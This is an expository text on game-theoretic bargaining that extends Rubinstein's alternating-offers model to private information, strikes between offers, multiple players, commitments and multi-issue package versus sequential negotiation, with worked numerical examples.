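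### When the players don't know each other's preferences

Suppose player 1 has a discount factor of 0.9 and knows only that player 2's is either 0.95 or 0.5. If he knew she was the patient type, he would have to offer her 0.655 of a divisible pie. If he knew she was the impatient type, 0.091 would be enough. Whichever type she is, she gains by claiming to be patient, so he can't rely on what she tells him.

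Player 1 can learn more from a refusal. Suppose he offers player 2 a share of 0.4 and takes a refusal as proof that she is patient. She can then propose (0.310, 0.690) in round 2, and he accepts, as he would from any opponent he knew to be patient. That deal is worth 0.655 now to a patient player 2, so she refuses the 0.4, but only 0.345 to an impatient player 2, who therefore takes the 0.4. Player 1's inference is correct because an impatient player 2 does better by accepting his offer than by imitating a patient one.

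Player 1 can learn whether player 2 is patient by offering 0.4, but if she is patient, they agree a round late. He could avoid the delay by offering 0.655, which either type would accept, but he would keep only 0.345. Offering 0.4 leaves him 0.6 if she is impatient and a deal worth 0.279 to him now if she is patient, so it is the better choice if he thinks the chance that she is impatient is more than about one in five.

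Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, explain costly disputes in general by bargainers' incentive to misrepresent what they know. Words alone are therefore not credible, so bargainers may have to endure a strike or a lawsuit to show that their position is strong. But delay is avoidable when the uncertainty is about patience. Both players know there is a pie to divide, so if they adopted a fixed split beforehand, they would have nothing to signal and could agree at once.

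That remedy fails if they don't know whether there is a pie at all. Suppose the lowest price a homeowner would accept and the highest price a buyer would pay are each equally likely to be anything from $200,000 to $300,000, and each person knows only their own figure. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary procedure can then guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the house more than the owner does, unless an outsider subsidizes it.

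Ausubel and colleagues prove that the buyer and the owner must each receive the whole gain from the sale to have no reason to lie. That adds up to twice the gain the sale creates. An organizer could cover the shortfall by charging both of them to take part, but a charge high enough to do so would drive away the least eager buyers and owners.

In the house example, the best procedure produces a sale only when the buyer values the house at least $25,000 more than the owner does, and it captures 84 per cent of the possible gains. One way to run it is to have both people name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the owner's. In the best equilibrium, an owner who would accept $240,000 asks for about $251,700 and a buyer who would pay $260,000 offers about $248,300, so they miss a deal worth $20,000 to them in total.

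Once the two sides have seen each other's prices, they can work out that they have missed a deal that would have benefited both. Only the rules stop them from trying again, and it is hard to enforce a rule that makes people walk away from a gain they both know about. If they can keep talking, the loss takes the form of delay. Ausubel and colleagues show that the theorem still holds for bargaining over time if both sides discount at the same rate.

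How long the delay lasts depends on who has private information. Wittbrodt (2026), in *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, recalls that when only one side has private information and the other side makes all the offers, the delay shrinks to zero as the players become more patient, at least if their strategies are close to stationary. A buyer who expects the seller to cut the price soon won't pay a high price now, so the seller cuts it almost at once.

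Chatterjee and Samuelson's *Bargaining With Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1987) covers the harder case in which both sides have private information, take turns making offers with no deadline, and may have nothing to gain from a deal. The model has an equilibrium, which is unique except in special cases. The stronger a player's relative bargaining position, the more likely that player is to capture the gains. Under full information, greater patience instead guarantees a player a larger share. So uncertainty about the other side's preferences needn't allow as many outcomes as a pie made of coins does.

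### When the players can hurt each other between offers

*Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) shows that players may agree late even when each knows everything about the other. Their delay can't be a signal, as it is in Chatterjee and Samuelson's model and others the paper lists. The game differs from Rubinstein's in what happens after a refusal. A union whose wage claim has failed can strike this week or keep working at the old wage, then choose again next week. Fernandez and Glazer (1991) and Haller and Holden (1990) had already found that this choice produces several equilibria, some with strikes.

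In Busch and Wen's model, a deal gives the players a gain of 1 to share in every round from then on. After each refusal, they play a one-round game with its own payoffs. In their first example, we can think of each player as choosing whether to cooperate or obstruct until the next offer. If both cooperate, each gets 0.4. If both obstruct, each gets nothing. If only one obstructs, that player gets 0.6 and the other loses 0.2. Whatever the other does, a player gets 0.2 more by obstructing than by cooperating.

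If both players obstruct after every refusal, they get nothing until they agree, just as in Rubinstein's game, and player 1 keeps 0.526 when δ is 0.9. Another equilibrium gives him only 0.316. In it, whenever player 2 refuses an offer, she obstructs and he cooperates, so she collects 0.6 for that round. He gives up 0.2 by not obstructing, and she compensates him in her next offer. That leaves her with 0.4 from each refusal, so he has to offer her more to get her to accept. When he refuses an offer, both obstruct and he gets nothing for the round.

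If Player 2 kept the compensation for herself, the players would go back to obstructing after every refusal, and she would lose more than she had saved. This deters her only if she cares enough about later rounds, and a discount factor of 0.9 is high enough here.

The roles can also be reversed, so that player 1 profits from refusing. If the players are patient enough, they can use these two equilibria as punishments to support, in equilibrium, any possible result that gives each player more than 0.3 per round. For example, they can cooperate after every refusal, get 0.4 each per round, and never sign a deal that would give them another 0.2 to share.

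Busch and Wen's second example is similar but has only one equilibrium. A player who obstructs alone gets 0.9, and the other loses 1.1. If player 2 wants to obstruct while player 1 cooperates, she has to compensate him for the 1.1 he could save by obstructing too, but she gains only 0.9. If she wants both to cooperate, she gains 0.4 but has to compensate him for the 0.5 he gives up by not obstructing. Both arrangements would leave her worse off, so both players obstruct after any refusal, and they agree at once on Rubinstein's split. In general, the equilibrium is unique when neither player could ever profit from compensating the other for not obstructing.

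Bargaining can stall or end in many different ways when this week's strike can depend on last week's offer. If the players had to follow a fixed schedule of strikes, each would again have a single equilibrium payoff and the first offer could settle the game, even though payoffs would still change between offers. Busch and Wen assume that each player sees everything the other does, including the probabilities behind any random choice. Without that assumption, the range of results would be narrower, but their conclusions would otherwise stand.

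### More than two players

Herrero and Shaked argue that three players can sustain any split because a responder who rejects a proposal for a different split gets the whole pie in the next round. We still need to explain why the other two players would let her have it.

Suppose player 1 has departed from the expected split, and player 2 has refused his proposal and now demands everything. If player 3 refused her demand, he would become the proposer, but the others would treat any proposal he made as a new departure. Whatever he proposed, one of the other two would get no more than half, and that player would refuse and demand everything. Player 3 would end up with nothing, so he may as well accept nothing now. The same reasoning applies to player 1.

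Players are therefore rewarded only for rejecting an offer that broke the pattern, and each player enforces the rule because the next player would enforce it too. Ray notes that these punishments are strong enough to sustain wasteful outcomes as well. They also work with less patient players as the number of players grows. With n players, at least one responder gets no more than 1/(n − 1) of the pie, so the discount factor must exceed 1/(n − 1), which is 0.5 with three players and 0.1 with eleven.

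If we allow only stationary strategies, the players again have a single equilibrium split, which approaches equal shares as they become more patient. The split depends slightly on how the next proposer is chosen. With three players and a discount factor of 0.9, a responder gets 0.321 if the first to refuse makes the next offer and 0.3 if a lottery decides. Carraro and Sgobbi (2007), in *Modelling Negotiated Decision Making*, consider stationarity a rather strong restriction and prefer to change the rules of the game. In a model by Krishna and Serrano (1996), a player who likes her share can take it and leave while the others go on bargaining, and the equilibrium is unique for any number of players. Once all but two have left, those two are playing Rubinstein's game, which has only one outcome, so the threats that sustain the other splits are not credible.

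Carraro and Sgobbi also describe an efficient delay. Suppose the pie has a size of 1 today but is equally likely to be 1 or 1.5 in the next round. With a discount factor of 0.9, the next pie is worth 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125 today on average, so the players do better to wait. Merlo and Wilson (1995) showed that a game with a pie of random size has one stationary equilibrium, which is efficient even when it involves delay. But if a deal doesn't need everyone's consent, the players may settle too soon. Eraslan and Merlo (2002) found that a player may accept part of a small pie today because she fears that the others will leave her out when the pie is larger.

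### When a player can make a commitment

Players in Rubinstein's model can't commit themselves in advance to a demand. In an example from Schelling, by contrast, union officials who expect management to offer $1.60 stir up their members to insist on $2, so that the officials can't accept less. The effect of such a commitment on the talks depends on how long it lasts.

Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, study commitments that last for one round. For example, a company might give its delegates a minimum for today's meeting and new instructions tomorrow. At the start of each round, both players can commit not to settle for less than some share, at a small cost that rises with the share. The proposer makes no commitment, since he can propose the split he wants without that cost. The responder does commit, and she can push the proposer's share down until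 he is indifferent between settling now and waiting.

Let z be the responder's share. If the proposer waits a round, he becomes the responder and gets z, which is worth δz now. The current responder can therefore hold out for everything above δz, so z = 1 − δz and z = 1/(1 + δ), which is the proposer's share in Rubinstein's game. With a discount factor of 0.9, player 1 now gets 0.474 when he moves first and player 2 gets 0.526. These figures are the limit as the number of rounds grows and the costs shrink toward zero. The players still agree at once, and the outcome is still unique.

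Permanent commitments are more dangerous. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) found that both players may try to commit to incompatible demands if trying costs little and may fail. Suppose each attempt succeeds half the time. If only one player succeeds, that player takes the whole pie. If both succeed, they get nothing, and if both fail, they split the pie evenly. When player 2 tries, player 1 gets 0.375 on average by trying and 0.25 by not trying. When player 2 doesn't try, player 1 gets 0.75 by trying and 0.5 by not trying. Both therefore try, and they deadlock a quarter of the time.

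A player may not need a real commitment if the other side suspects her of being stubborn. In models by Abreu and Gul (2000) and others, one side thinks the other might never accept less than a certain share. A flexible player can then win concessions by acting stubborn, which delays the deal. Miettinen and Perea note that this effect may disappear if the players have outside options, as Compte and Jehiel showed in 2002. A player with a better option elsewhere doesn't have to wait to find out whether the other is bluffing.

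### When a player loses track of the round

A player who can't tell how many rounds are left is hard to threaten with a deadline. Wittbrodt calls this absentmindedness, though it doesn't have to involve forgetting. For example, a bargaining committee's mandate may give it a fixed list of deals it can accept. Its members know when the deadline is, but they can't accept other deals as it approaches.

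Suppose player 1 makes all the offers before a deadline and can propose only two deals. One is worth 0.6 to him and 0.4 to player 2, and the other is worth 0.4 to him and 0.6 to her. If she could count the rounds, he would get the deal he prefers immediately, because he makes the last offer.

If player 2 can't count the rounds, she may refuse the deal that is worse for her in the hope of a better offer. With two rounds and a discount factor above two-thirds, the game has three kinds of equilibrium. In the first, player 1 demands his favourite deal and she accepts at once. In the second, he offers her favourite at once because she would probably refuse his. In the third, she accepts his favourite with probability two-thirds. In the last round, he then expects 0.4 whether he demands his favourite (two-thirds of 0.6) or offers hers.

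With a discount factor of 0.9, he demands his favourite in round 1 and, if she refuses, demands it again one time in three. The players fail to agree in round 1 a third of the time, and the deadline passes without a deal in one case out of 27. As long as the players' patience is above the threshold, the chance of a refusal in round 1 doesn't depend on how patient they are or how far away the deadline is.

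This kind of delay is possible for a much narrower range of discount factors if it is the proposer who loses count of the rounds. Player 2 then knows when the last round has come and will accept anything in it, so a patient player 1 can repeat his demand until she gives in. With the same two deals and two rounds, Wittbrodt's conditions allow this delay only if the discount factor is between about 0.67 and 0.74.

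Wittbrodt shows that when the pie is divisible, delay is possible only if the discount factor is exactly 1. Otherwise player 1 takes the whole pie at once, as he does when he makes all the offers without a deadline, because player 2 would always accept a little less now than she hopes to get later. When there are only two fixed deals, or when the smallest coin is too large, he can't make the slightly better offer that would end the wait.

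### How much the result depends on each premise

Rubinstein's result depends most on both players knowing that there is a gain to share. If they don't know this, some deals come late or fall through under any voluntary procedure that needs no outside subsidy. Most other changes to the model leave a good equilibrium in place but add bad ones. The second most important condition is that there are only two players. With a third player, every split is possible if the discount factor is above 0.5.

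The third most important assumption is that nothing else happens between offers. It is false for most firms and unions, but this matters only if they are patient and one side can profit from paying the other to hold back. The assumption that neither side can make commitments matters a little less, because a commitment can delay a deal only if it outlasts the round, and words alone don't bind anybody for that long.

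Divisibility would matter little if offers were always slow. With one offer a day, a discount rate of 10 per cent a year and a smallest unit of one cent, the division of less than $37 of a $50,000 pie is undetermined. With one offer a minute, the division of the whole sum is undetermined. Keeping count of the rounds matters least, since losing count causes no delay if the pie is divisible and waiting has any cost.

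## What changes when the pie has several categories and every offer covers them all?

With a single pie, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players can waste value only by waiting. But most negotiations cover several categories, such as price, delivery date and quality, which can each be divided separately. Economists usually call these issues. The two sides rarely give them the same relative importance, so players can also waste value by giving a category to the player who cares relatively less about it.

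Suppose two companies, players 1 and 2, share the income from a joint venture in two countries, X and Y. Player 1 is based in X and player 2 in Y, and each loses half of its income from the other country to tax. The income from each country is a category of size 1. Player 1 values a unit of X at 1 and a unit of Y at 1/2, player 2 has the reverse values, and each player's payoff is the sum over both categories. Both get 0.75 if they split each category evenly, but 1 if player 1 takes all of X and player 2 takes all of Y, even though the venture's total income is the same.

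This trade is possible only because the players' relative values differ. If both valued X at 1 and Y at 1/2, their payoffs would add up to 1.5 however they divided the categories, so they would in effect be bargaining over a single pie of size 1.5.

Real negotiators often miss such trades. According to *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), they tend to treat every issue as if one side's gain must be the other's loss, even as they learn that the other side has different priorities. Rubinstein's players don't make this mistake, because they know each other's preferences and can work out every possible trade.

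### The frontier of efficient agreements

On a graph with player 1's payoff on the horizontal axis and player 2's on the vertical axis, the line of efficient divisions starts at (1.5, 0), where player 1 has everything. If he gives player 2 some of Y, he loses 1/2 per unit and she gains 1, so the line climbs steeply to the left until it reaches (1, 1), where she has all of Y. From there he can only give her X. He loses 1 per unit and she gains 1/2, so the line climbs more gently to (0, 1.5), where she has everything.

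This bent line is the frontier. The players can't reach any point above it, and an agreement is efficient only if its payoffs lie on it. The even split of both categories, at (0.75, 0.75), lies below it. So does (0.5, 0.5), the result if player 1 gives away all of X and keeps Y.

The same rule gives the frontier for any number of categories. Each category goes first to the player who values it relatively more, and the players need to divide at most one of them. Suppose player 1 values X at 10 and Y at 9, while player 2 values X at 10 and Y at 1. Both prefer X, but player 1 should get all of Y before he gets any of X. If he gave player 2 a unit of Y, he would lose 9 and she would gain only 1, whereas if he gave her a unit of X, he would lose 10 and she would gain 10.

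### Solving the example

Suppose both players in the original example have a discount factor of 0.9 and take turns making package offers, with no deadline. A package offer proposes a split of every category, and the responder must accept or reject the whole package.

Suppose that player 1 proposes to keep all of X and a share y of Y, and that player 2, when it is her turn, proposes to keep all of Y and a share x of X. Each responder must be indifferent between accepting and waiting a round to propose:

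1 − y = 0.9(1 + x/2)

1 − x = 0.9(1 + y/2).

Subtracting one equation from the other gives x = y. Then 0.1 = 1.45y, so y is about 0.069. The proposer takes all of his better category and about 7 per cent of the other, which gives him 1.034 and the responder 0.931.

When δ is 0.99, the proposer takes only 0.7 per cent of the other category, and as δ approaches 1, each player takes only their preferred category. This is Nash's solution, because the product of the payoffs is largest at the bend. Pęski (2019), in *Alternating-Offer Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Mechanisms*, points out that Rubinstein's argument gives unique payoffs for any pie with several parts if the players know each other's preferences, and that these payoffs approach Nash's solution as δ approaches 1.

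The exact split depends on who may propose next. In *Delays and Partial Agreements in Multi-Issue Bargaining*, Acharya and Ortner (2012) let a fair coin choose the proposer in every round. With the example's values and discount factor, their formulas give the proposer all of the category he values more and 12.9 per cent of the other. His payoff is 1.065 and the responder's is 0.871. She accepts less because she would have only an even chance of making the next offer if she refused.

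The bend also weakens the effect of patience. If player 1's discount factor is 0.95 and player 2's is 0.9, he gets 0.690 of a single pie and she gets 0.310. With package offers, he takes all of X and 9.9 per cent of Y, for payoffs of 1.049 to him and 0.901 to her. Any more would have to come out of Y, where she loses twice as much as he gains, so she would reject it. When the rounds are very short, each player takes one category unless one of them discounts more than twice as fast as the other.

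### Settling each category on its own

Suppose instead that the companies send one pair of negotiators to settle X and another to settle Y. Each pair plays Rubinstein's game and ignores the other pair, and player 1's side opens both talks. Player 1 gets 0.526 of each category and player 2 gets 0.474, so their payoffs are 0.789 and 0.711. Package offers give each player 31 per cent more than these separate talks.

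Both pairs agree in round 1, so the waste comes from the terms of the deal, not from delay. Player 1 could afterwards swap his Y for player 2's X, unit for unit, until she had no X left, leaving him with 1.026 and her with 0.947. The separate procedure is wasteful only if something prevents this swap, for instance if the players use up their shares at once or the two talks are run by departments that don't communicate.

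Players who can choose what their offers cover should therefore tend to make package offers. Inderst (1998), in *Multi-Issue Bargaining with Endogenous Agenda*, reaches this conclusion for bargaining without a deadline, but also finds there can be several equilibria, some with considerable delay.

### Adding a deadline, and taking it away

The table shows what happens if the players have a known last round. Player 1 makes the opening offer in every case.

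| Rounds | Who makes the last offer | Player 1, package | Player 2, package | Player 1, separate | Player 2, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| 3 | Player 1 | 1.365 | 0.27 | 1.365 | 0.135 |
| 4 | Player 2 | 0.543 | 1.229 | 0.272 | 1.229 |
| 5 | Player 1 | 1.256 | 0.489 | 1.256 | 0.244 |
| 6 | Player 2 | 0.740 | 1.130 | 0.370 | 1.130 |
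| 7 | Player 1 | 1.167 | 0.666 | 1.167 | 0.333 |
| No deadline | Nobody | 1.034 | 0.931 | 0.789 | 0.711 |

We get the package figures by working backwards, as with a single pie. With two rounds, player 2 could take everything in round 2, which is worth 1.35 to her now. To give her that much while giving up as little as possible, player 1 offers all of Y and 0.7 of X, which leaves him with a payoff of 0.3. With three rounds, player 2 would get a payoff of 0.3 in round 2 if she refused, which is worth 0.27 now, so player 1 gives her 0.27 of Y and keeps a payoff of 1.365.

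In each of these games, the player who makes the last offer gets the same payoff from a package as from separate deals, and the other player gets twice as much from a package whenever there is more than one round. With two rounds, player 2 gets 1.35 under either procedure, and player 1 gains because a package lets him give her that amount while giving up less himself. With three rounds, player 2 would get twice as much in round 2 if she rejected his first offer, so he has to offer her twice as much in round 1. But he can now give her that amount entirely in Y, which is worth half as much to him as to her, so his own payoff doesn't change.

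The deadline also stops mattering sooner. Player 1's payoff from a package rises only from 1.029 with 12 rounds to 1.037 with 13, while his share of a single pie would still jump from 0.378 to 0.660. Once both payoffs are close to 1, each proposer gives the responder part of the category he himself values less. A change of 0.1 in the responder's expected payoff next round then changes the proposer's payoff by only 0.045, compared with 0.09 on a single pie.

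Player 1's package payoffs in the table are also bounds on what a proposer can get in the game without a deadline. We get these bounds by narrowing the range of possible replies, as with a single pie. The upper bound falls from 1.5 to 1.365, 1.256 and 1.167, while the lower bound rises from 0.3 to 0.543 and 0.740. Both converge to 1.034, so the opening proposer gets exactly that in every equilibrium.

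The players still agree immediately, for the same reason as with a single pie. Their equilibrium payoffs, 1.034 and 0.931, lie on the frontier, and every deal in round 2 falls below the frontier because waiting lowers payoffs.

### Many categories and three procedures

Two categories are easy to handle by inspection. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2011), in *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines*, study any number of them, with software agents in mind that bargain for their owners. They compare three procedures for players who take turns making offers before a known last round:

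- package: each offer covers all categories, and the responder accepts or rejects the whole offer;
- simultaneous: the players sort the categories into groups and settle all groups at the same time, but independently;
- sequential: the players settle the groups one after another.

In the package procedure, the proposer has to give the responder her continuation value while losing as little payoff as possible himself. Suppose he starts with every category. For each one, he divides its value to him by its value to her, which gives the payoff he loses for each unit she gains. He gives away the category with the lowest ratio, then the next lowest, and stops when she has enough, usually partway through a category. In the X and Y example, the ratio is 2 for X and 1/2 for Y, so he gives away Y first. This works for the same reason that someone filling a bag with gold dust, silver dust and sand should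 start with whatever is worth most per kilogram.

Fatima and colleagues give an example with three categories, two rounds and a discount factor of 0.5. Player 1 values the categories at 1, 2 and 3, and player 2 values them at 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Player 2 can take everything in round 2, which is worth 0.875 to her now. If player 1 offers a package covering all three categories, he gives her seven-eighths of the one they both value at 1 and keeps the rest, which is worth 5.125 to him. If they settle the category he values at 3 by itself and the other two as a package, he has to give her half of that category. He gives up 1.5 for a share worth 0.125 to her, so he ends up with 3.75 while she still gets 0.875.

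They conclude that the package is the best procedure for both players, however they might otherwise group the categories. The simultaneous procedure comes next. The sequential procedure comes last because each later group has to wait, and its value shrinks in the meantime. (This holds if the same player opens and each group gets the same number of rounds.)

The claim about the package is too strong. The argument for it is that a package allows every trade that smaller groups allow, and more. But a single package also changes what each player can expect after a refusal, and that can hurt one of them. Suppose player 1 values three categories A, B and C at 10, 10 and 20, and player 2 values them at 20, 1 and 10. If the players are very patient and the deadline is far away, each negotiation ends close to Nash's solution. With a package, player 1 takes B and C, worth 30 to him, and player 2 takes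 A, worth 20 to her. If they settle A and B together and C by itself, he takes B, she takes A, and they halve C. He then gets 20 and she gets 25, so given the choice, she would refuse to put everything into one package.

This can also happen when the deadline is near. With six rounds and a discount factor of 0.9, she gets 24.0 from the package and 25.5 from the two groups. The package is never worse for either player than settling every category by itself when all categories lose value at the same rate, as in the X and Y example.

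### How hard the offers are to compute

Computing the opening offer in a package takes a number of steps proportional to m times n, where m is the number of categories and n is the number of rounds. Ten categories and 20 rounds require a few hundred simple operations. Fatima and colleagues give a lower figure for the other two procedures, M times n, where M is the number of categories in the largest group. But the groups together contain all m categories, so these procedures save time only if several people or computers work on different groups at once.

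If two categories have the same ratio of values, the proposer doesn't care which he gives away first, so several packages are possible, but all of them give the players the same payoffs. When the value of a share in one category depends on the shares in others, the method still works if a player's total payoff remains a weighted sum of the shares. For more complicated payoffs, Fatima and colleagues expect that the players could only approximate the best package, so the deal might not be efficient.

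### When the players don't know which category the other prefers

To trade categories, each player must know what the other wants. Fatima and colleagues also study players who know only the r possible sets of values the other side might have and the probability of each. The proposer works out the best offer for each possible opponent and makes the one with the highest expected payoff. If the responder refuses, the proposer rules out the opponent that offer was designed for. Each player proposes only every other round, so agreement may take until round 2r − 1 (round 5 with three possible opponents), or until the deadline if that comes first.

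They again find the package best for both players in expectation, but the computation grows much faster, roughly with the cube of r. With a deadline of 20 rounds, going from five possible opponents to ten makes the computation about eleven times as long. In *On Efficient Procedures for Multi-Issue Negotiation*, Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings also favour the package when each player is instead unsure of the other's deadline.

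Pęski allows richer offers in a game without a deadline. Both players know player 1's preferences, but only player 2 knows her own. Either player can propose a procedure for dividing the pie, such as a menu of packages from which the other player chooses. With two categories and very short rounds, player 1 gets the same payoff in every equilibrium. This payoff is what he would get from the best menu for him that gives player 2, whatever her preferences, at least as much as she would get if he knew them.

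Suppose that player 1 has his usual values, and player 2 is one of two types. A Y-lover has player 2's usual values, 1/2 for X and 1 for Y, while the other type values X at 1 and Y at 0.8. Both players are very patient. If he knew she was a Y-lover, she would get all of Y, worth 1 to her. If he knew she was the other type, she would get all of Y and a tenth of X, worth 0.9 to her. A Y-lover would value this larger package at 1.05, so she would like him to mistake her for the other type.

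Player 1 can remove the temptation by offering a choice between all of Y and a package of 11/12 of Y and 1/6 of X. A Y-lover values both at 1, so she is content to take Y. The other type values all of Y at 0.8 and the package at 0.9, so she takes the package. Player 1 gets 1 from a Y-lover and 0.875 from the other type. Offering both types all of Y and a tenth of X would give him 0.9 for certain, so the menu is better for him if he thinks the chance of meeting a Y-lover is more than one in five.

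The menu leads to immediate agreement, but the division can be inefficient. If player 2 is the type who takes the mixed package, player 1 keeps 1/12 of Y, and both would gain if he traded it for a little of her X. They don't make this trade because the Y-lover would then want the mixed package too.

Menus are important to this result. If the players could propose only fixed packages, Pęski finds that there might be several equilibria, including one in which player 2 always does as badly as if player 1 were sure that she was the type who gets least. The result also depends on there being only two categories. With three or more, player 2 may get less than she would if player 1 knew her preferences. The later *Bargaining with Mechanisms* (Pęski 2022) replaces the two categories with a single indivisible good and a payment. The outcome is again unique, and a menu with at most three options is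 enough to produce it.

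## What changes when the categories are settled one at a time?

Package offers let the players trade one category for another, but many negotiators never make them. People often can't discuss many things at once, so they discuss them one at a time. Flamini's *First Things First?* gives as examples departmental meetings, talks between firms and unions, and a buyer who haggles over one item and then another.

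How much settling categories one at a time changes the outcome depends on two rules that are easy to confuse. The coverage rule determines whether an offer must include all the categories, any set the proposer chooses, or only one. The payout rule determines whether the players collect their share of each category as soon as they agree on it or only after they have agreed on every category. Busch and Horstmann (1999), in *The Game of Negotiations*, treat the two separately. Suppose the players agree on X in round 1 and on Y in round 3, and their discount factor is 0.9. If they collect as they agree, X keeps its full value and Y shrinks to 0.81 of its value. If they collect at the end, both shrink to 0.81.

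Both rules work by changing how much a refusal delays. When separate teams settle X and Y at the same time, refusing an offer on X delays only X. When the players settle the categories in turn and collect each share as they agree on it, a refusal delays the current category and all later ones. If they collect only at the end, it also delays the shares they have already agreed on. Refusing a package also delays everything, and the payout rule makes no difference because a package settles all the categories at once.

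### When the order is fixed

In the example of the two companies, player 1 still values X twice as much as Y, player 2 values Y twice as much as X, and both have a discount factor of 0.9. Now they must settle X before Y, and they receive their shares of each as soon as they agree on it. Whoever accepts an offer on X makes the first offer on Y without delay.

We can work backwards from Y. By the time the players reach it, they have collected their shares of X, so Y is a single pie. The player who makes the first offer on Y gets 0.526 of it and the other gets 0.474.

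In round 1, player 1 asks for all of X. If player 2 accepts, she opens the talks on Y and gets a payoff of 0.526. If she refuses, she delays Y as well as X. Player 1 could then wait until round 3 and get 1.237 (all of X and 0.474 of Y), which is worth 1.113 to him in round 2, so she would have to leave him 85 per cent of X. Her payoff would be 0.549, which is worth 0.494 in round 1, less than the 0.526 she gets by giving up X at once.

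If Y is settled first, player 1 is the one in a hurry to reach X, the category he cares about. He gets only 15 per cent of Y and then 47.4 per cent of X.

| Procedure (player 1 makes the first offer) | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Package | 1.034 | 0.931 |
| X first, collect as agreed | 1.237 | 0.526 |
| Y first, collect as agreed | 0.549 | 1.113 |
| X first, collect at the end | 1.000 | 1.000 |
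| Y first, collect at the end | 0.969 | 0.900 |

When the players receive each category as soon as they agree on it, the order of the categories matters far more than who makes the first offer. Settling X first gives an unequal but efficient deal, because player 2 gets none of X, the category she values less. Settling Y first gives a deal that is both unequal and inefficient, because she gets more than half of X while player 1 gets some of Y.

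Inderst proves that the order of the categories can matter however patient the players are. In this example, as the discount factor approaches 1, the payoffs approach 1.25 for player 1 and 0.5 for player 2 if X comes first, and the reverse if Y comes first. By contrast, the advantage of making the first offer on a single pie disappears as the players become more patient. Patient players lose little by refusing an offer, but each loses a different fraction of what is at stake in the category being negotiated, and the split depends on the relative size of those losses.

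If the players collect nothing until everything is settled, the order matters much less. Suppose player 1 has secured all of X but can't collect it until they agree on Y. Player 2 now demands all of Y. If he refuses, the most he can ask for a round later is a tenth of Y, which would bring his payoff to 1.05, worth 0.945 now. He would rather have X today, so he accepts. Player 2 can therefore give up X without worrying that she will get nothing in return, because he needs her agreement on Y to collect it. If they collected as they agreed, he would already have X and could bargain over Y separately.

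Tiedemann (2009), in *One Thing at a Time*, shows that this procedure, surprisingly, gives a higher average payoff than a package. Each player gets 1, whereas a package gives 1.034 to the player who moves first and 0.931 to the other, an average of 0.983. The proposer of a package uses his position to take a little of the category that the other player values more, and she loses twice what he gains. If the players don't yet know who will move first, both should prefer to settle the categories in turn and collect at the end. Once player 1 knows that he will move first, he prefers the package.

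Fershtman's *The importance of the agenda in bargaining* (1990) showed that settling the categories in a fixed order can shift the shares and waste value when the players disagree about which category matters more. Each player then has a reason to bargain over the agenda first. Tiedemann reports that if the players agree on which category matters more, the order in Fershtman's model changes only how much each player gets.

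In that model, the players collect their shares at the end, and a random draw decides who opens the talks on each category. According to Tiedemann, the player who moves first then prefers to start with the category he cares less about, which leads to waste. When Tiedemann has the players take strict turns instead, they almost always start with the category they prefer, and most of the waste disappears. Some remains when the discount factor is above about 0.82 and a player values the less important category at more than roughly half of the other. In that case, each player may end up with some of both categories. The waste thus depends on who opens the second set of talks, a procedural detail that real negotiators might hardly notice.

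### When the proposer chooses the category

Now suppose the order isn't fixed, so the proposer can raise either X or Y. Each offer must still cover a single category, and the players collect as they agree. Flamini, in *A Note on Agenda Restrictions in Multi-issue Bargaining*, explains why this rule, which In and Serrano studied, leads to many equilibria.

In the example, both fixed orders are now equilibria of the same game. If both players expect to start with X, player 1 opens by demanding all of it and gets 1.237. He has no reason to raise Y instead, and neither does player 2 when she proposes. Even if she gave him all of Y, he would get only 1.026 in total, less than the 1.113 he can get by waiting. If both expect to start with Y, the same reasoning applies with the players swapped, and player 1 gets 0.549.

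The problem comes from the shape of the frontier formed by the best available deals. If the players are very patient, the payoffs from deals that begin with X lie on a straight line from (1.25, 0.5) to (0.25, 1), and those from deals that begin with Y lie on a straight line from (1, 0.25) to (0.5, 1.25). The lines cross at (0.75, 0.75), which leaves a dent in the middle of the frontier. The balanced deal there gives each player 0.75, less than the 0.875 they would average by tossing a coin between the lopsided deals at (1.25, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.25). Economists call such a frontier non-concave. With package offers, the frontier bends outwards at (1, 1) instead, and there is only one equilibrium.

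Two immediate equilibria with such different payoffs can support delay, because each can serve as the punishment for one player if that player deviates. Suppose the players expect the first three offers to be refused. In round 1 player 1 demands all of Y, in round 2 player 2 demands all of X, and in round 3 player 1 demands all of Y again. In round 4 player 2 offers to halve X. Player 1 accepts, then makes the first offer on Y and gets 0.526 of it. Discounted to round 1, these deals are worth 0.556 to player 1 and 0.528 to player 2.

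Player 1 would like to prevent the delay by making a serious offer in round 1, but the players would then switch to the equilibrium that starts with Y, in which player 2 could get 1.237 a round later. He would have to give her 1.113 now to win her agreement, leaving himself 0.549, slightly less than he gets by waiting. Player 2 doesn't make a serious offer in round 2 because he would respond by switching to starting with X. With a discount factor of 0.99, the players can refuse 40 offers in the same way, and each ends up with about half of what an efficient deal would give.

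However, the players can't refuse offers forever in equilibrium. Once they agree on one category, the other is an ordinary single pie with a unique split that no threat can change. When player 2 proposes, the most she can hope for is therefore all of Y and a responder's share of X, together worth 1.237. This is worth 1.113 a round earlier, so she will accept any offer then that gives her slightly more, whatever she expects to happen after a refusal. Player 1 can make such an offer by giving her a little over 85 per cent of Y, and he still gets almost 0.549. He would rather do this than disagree endlessly, which would give him nothing.

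### When offers may cover any set of categories

The punishments fail if the proposer can combine categories. Suppose player 2 again expects 1.237 in the next round, so player 1 has to give her 1.113 now. With a package, he can do this by giving her all of Y and 23 per cent of X, which leaves him 0.774 instead of 0.549. Since he is sure of at least 0.774 when he proposes, she can't expect as much as 1.237, so he can offer her less. Repeating the argument raises his guaranteed payoff to 0.927, then 1.013, then 1.030, and so on towards the 1.034 he gets in the game with packages only.

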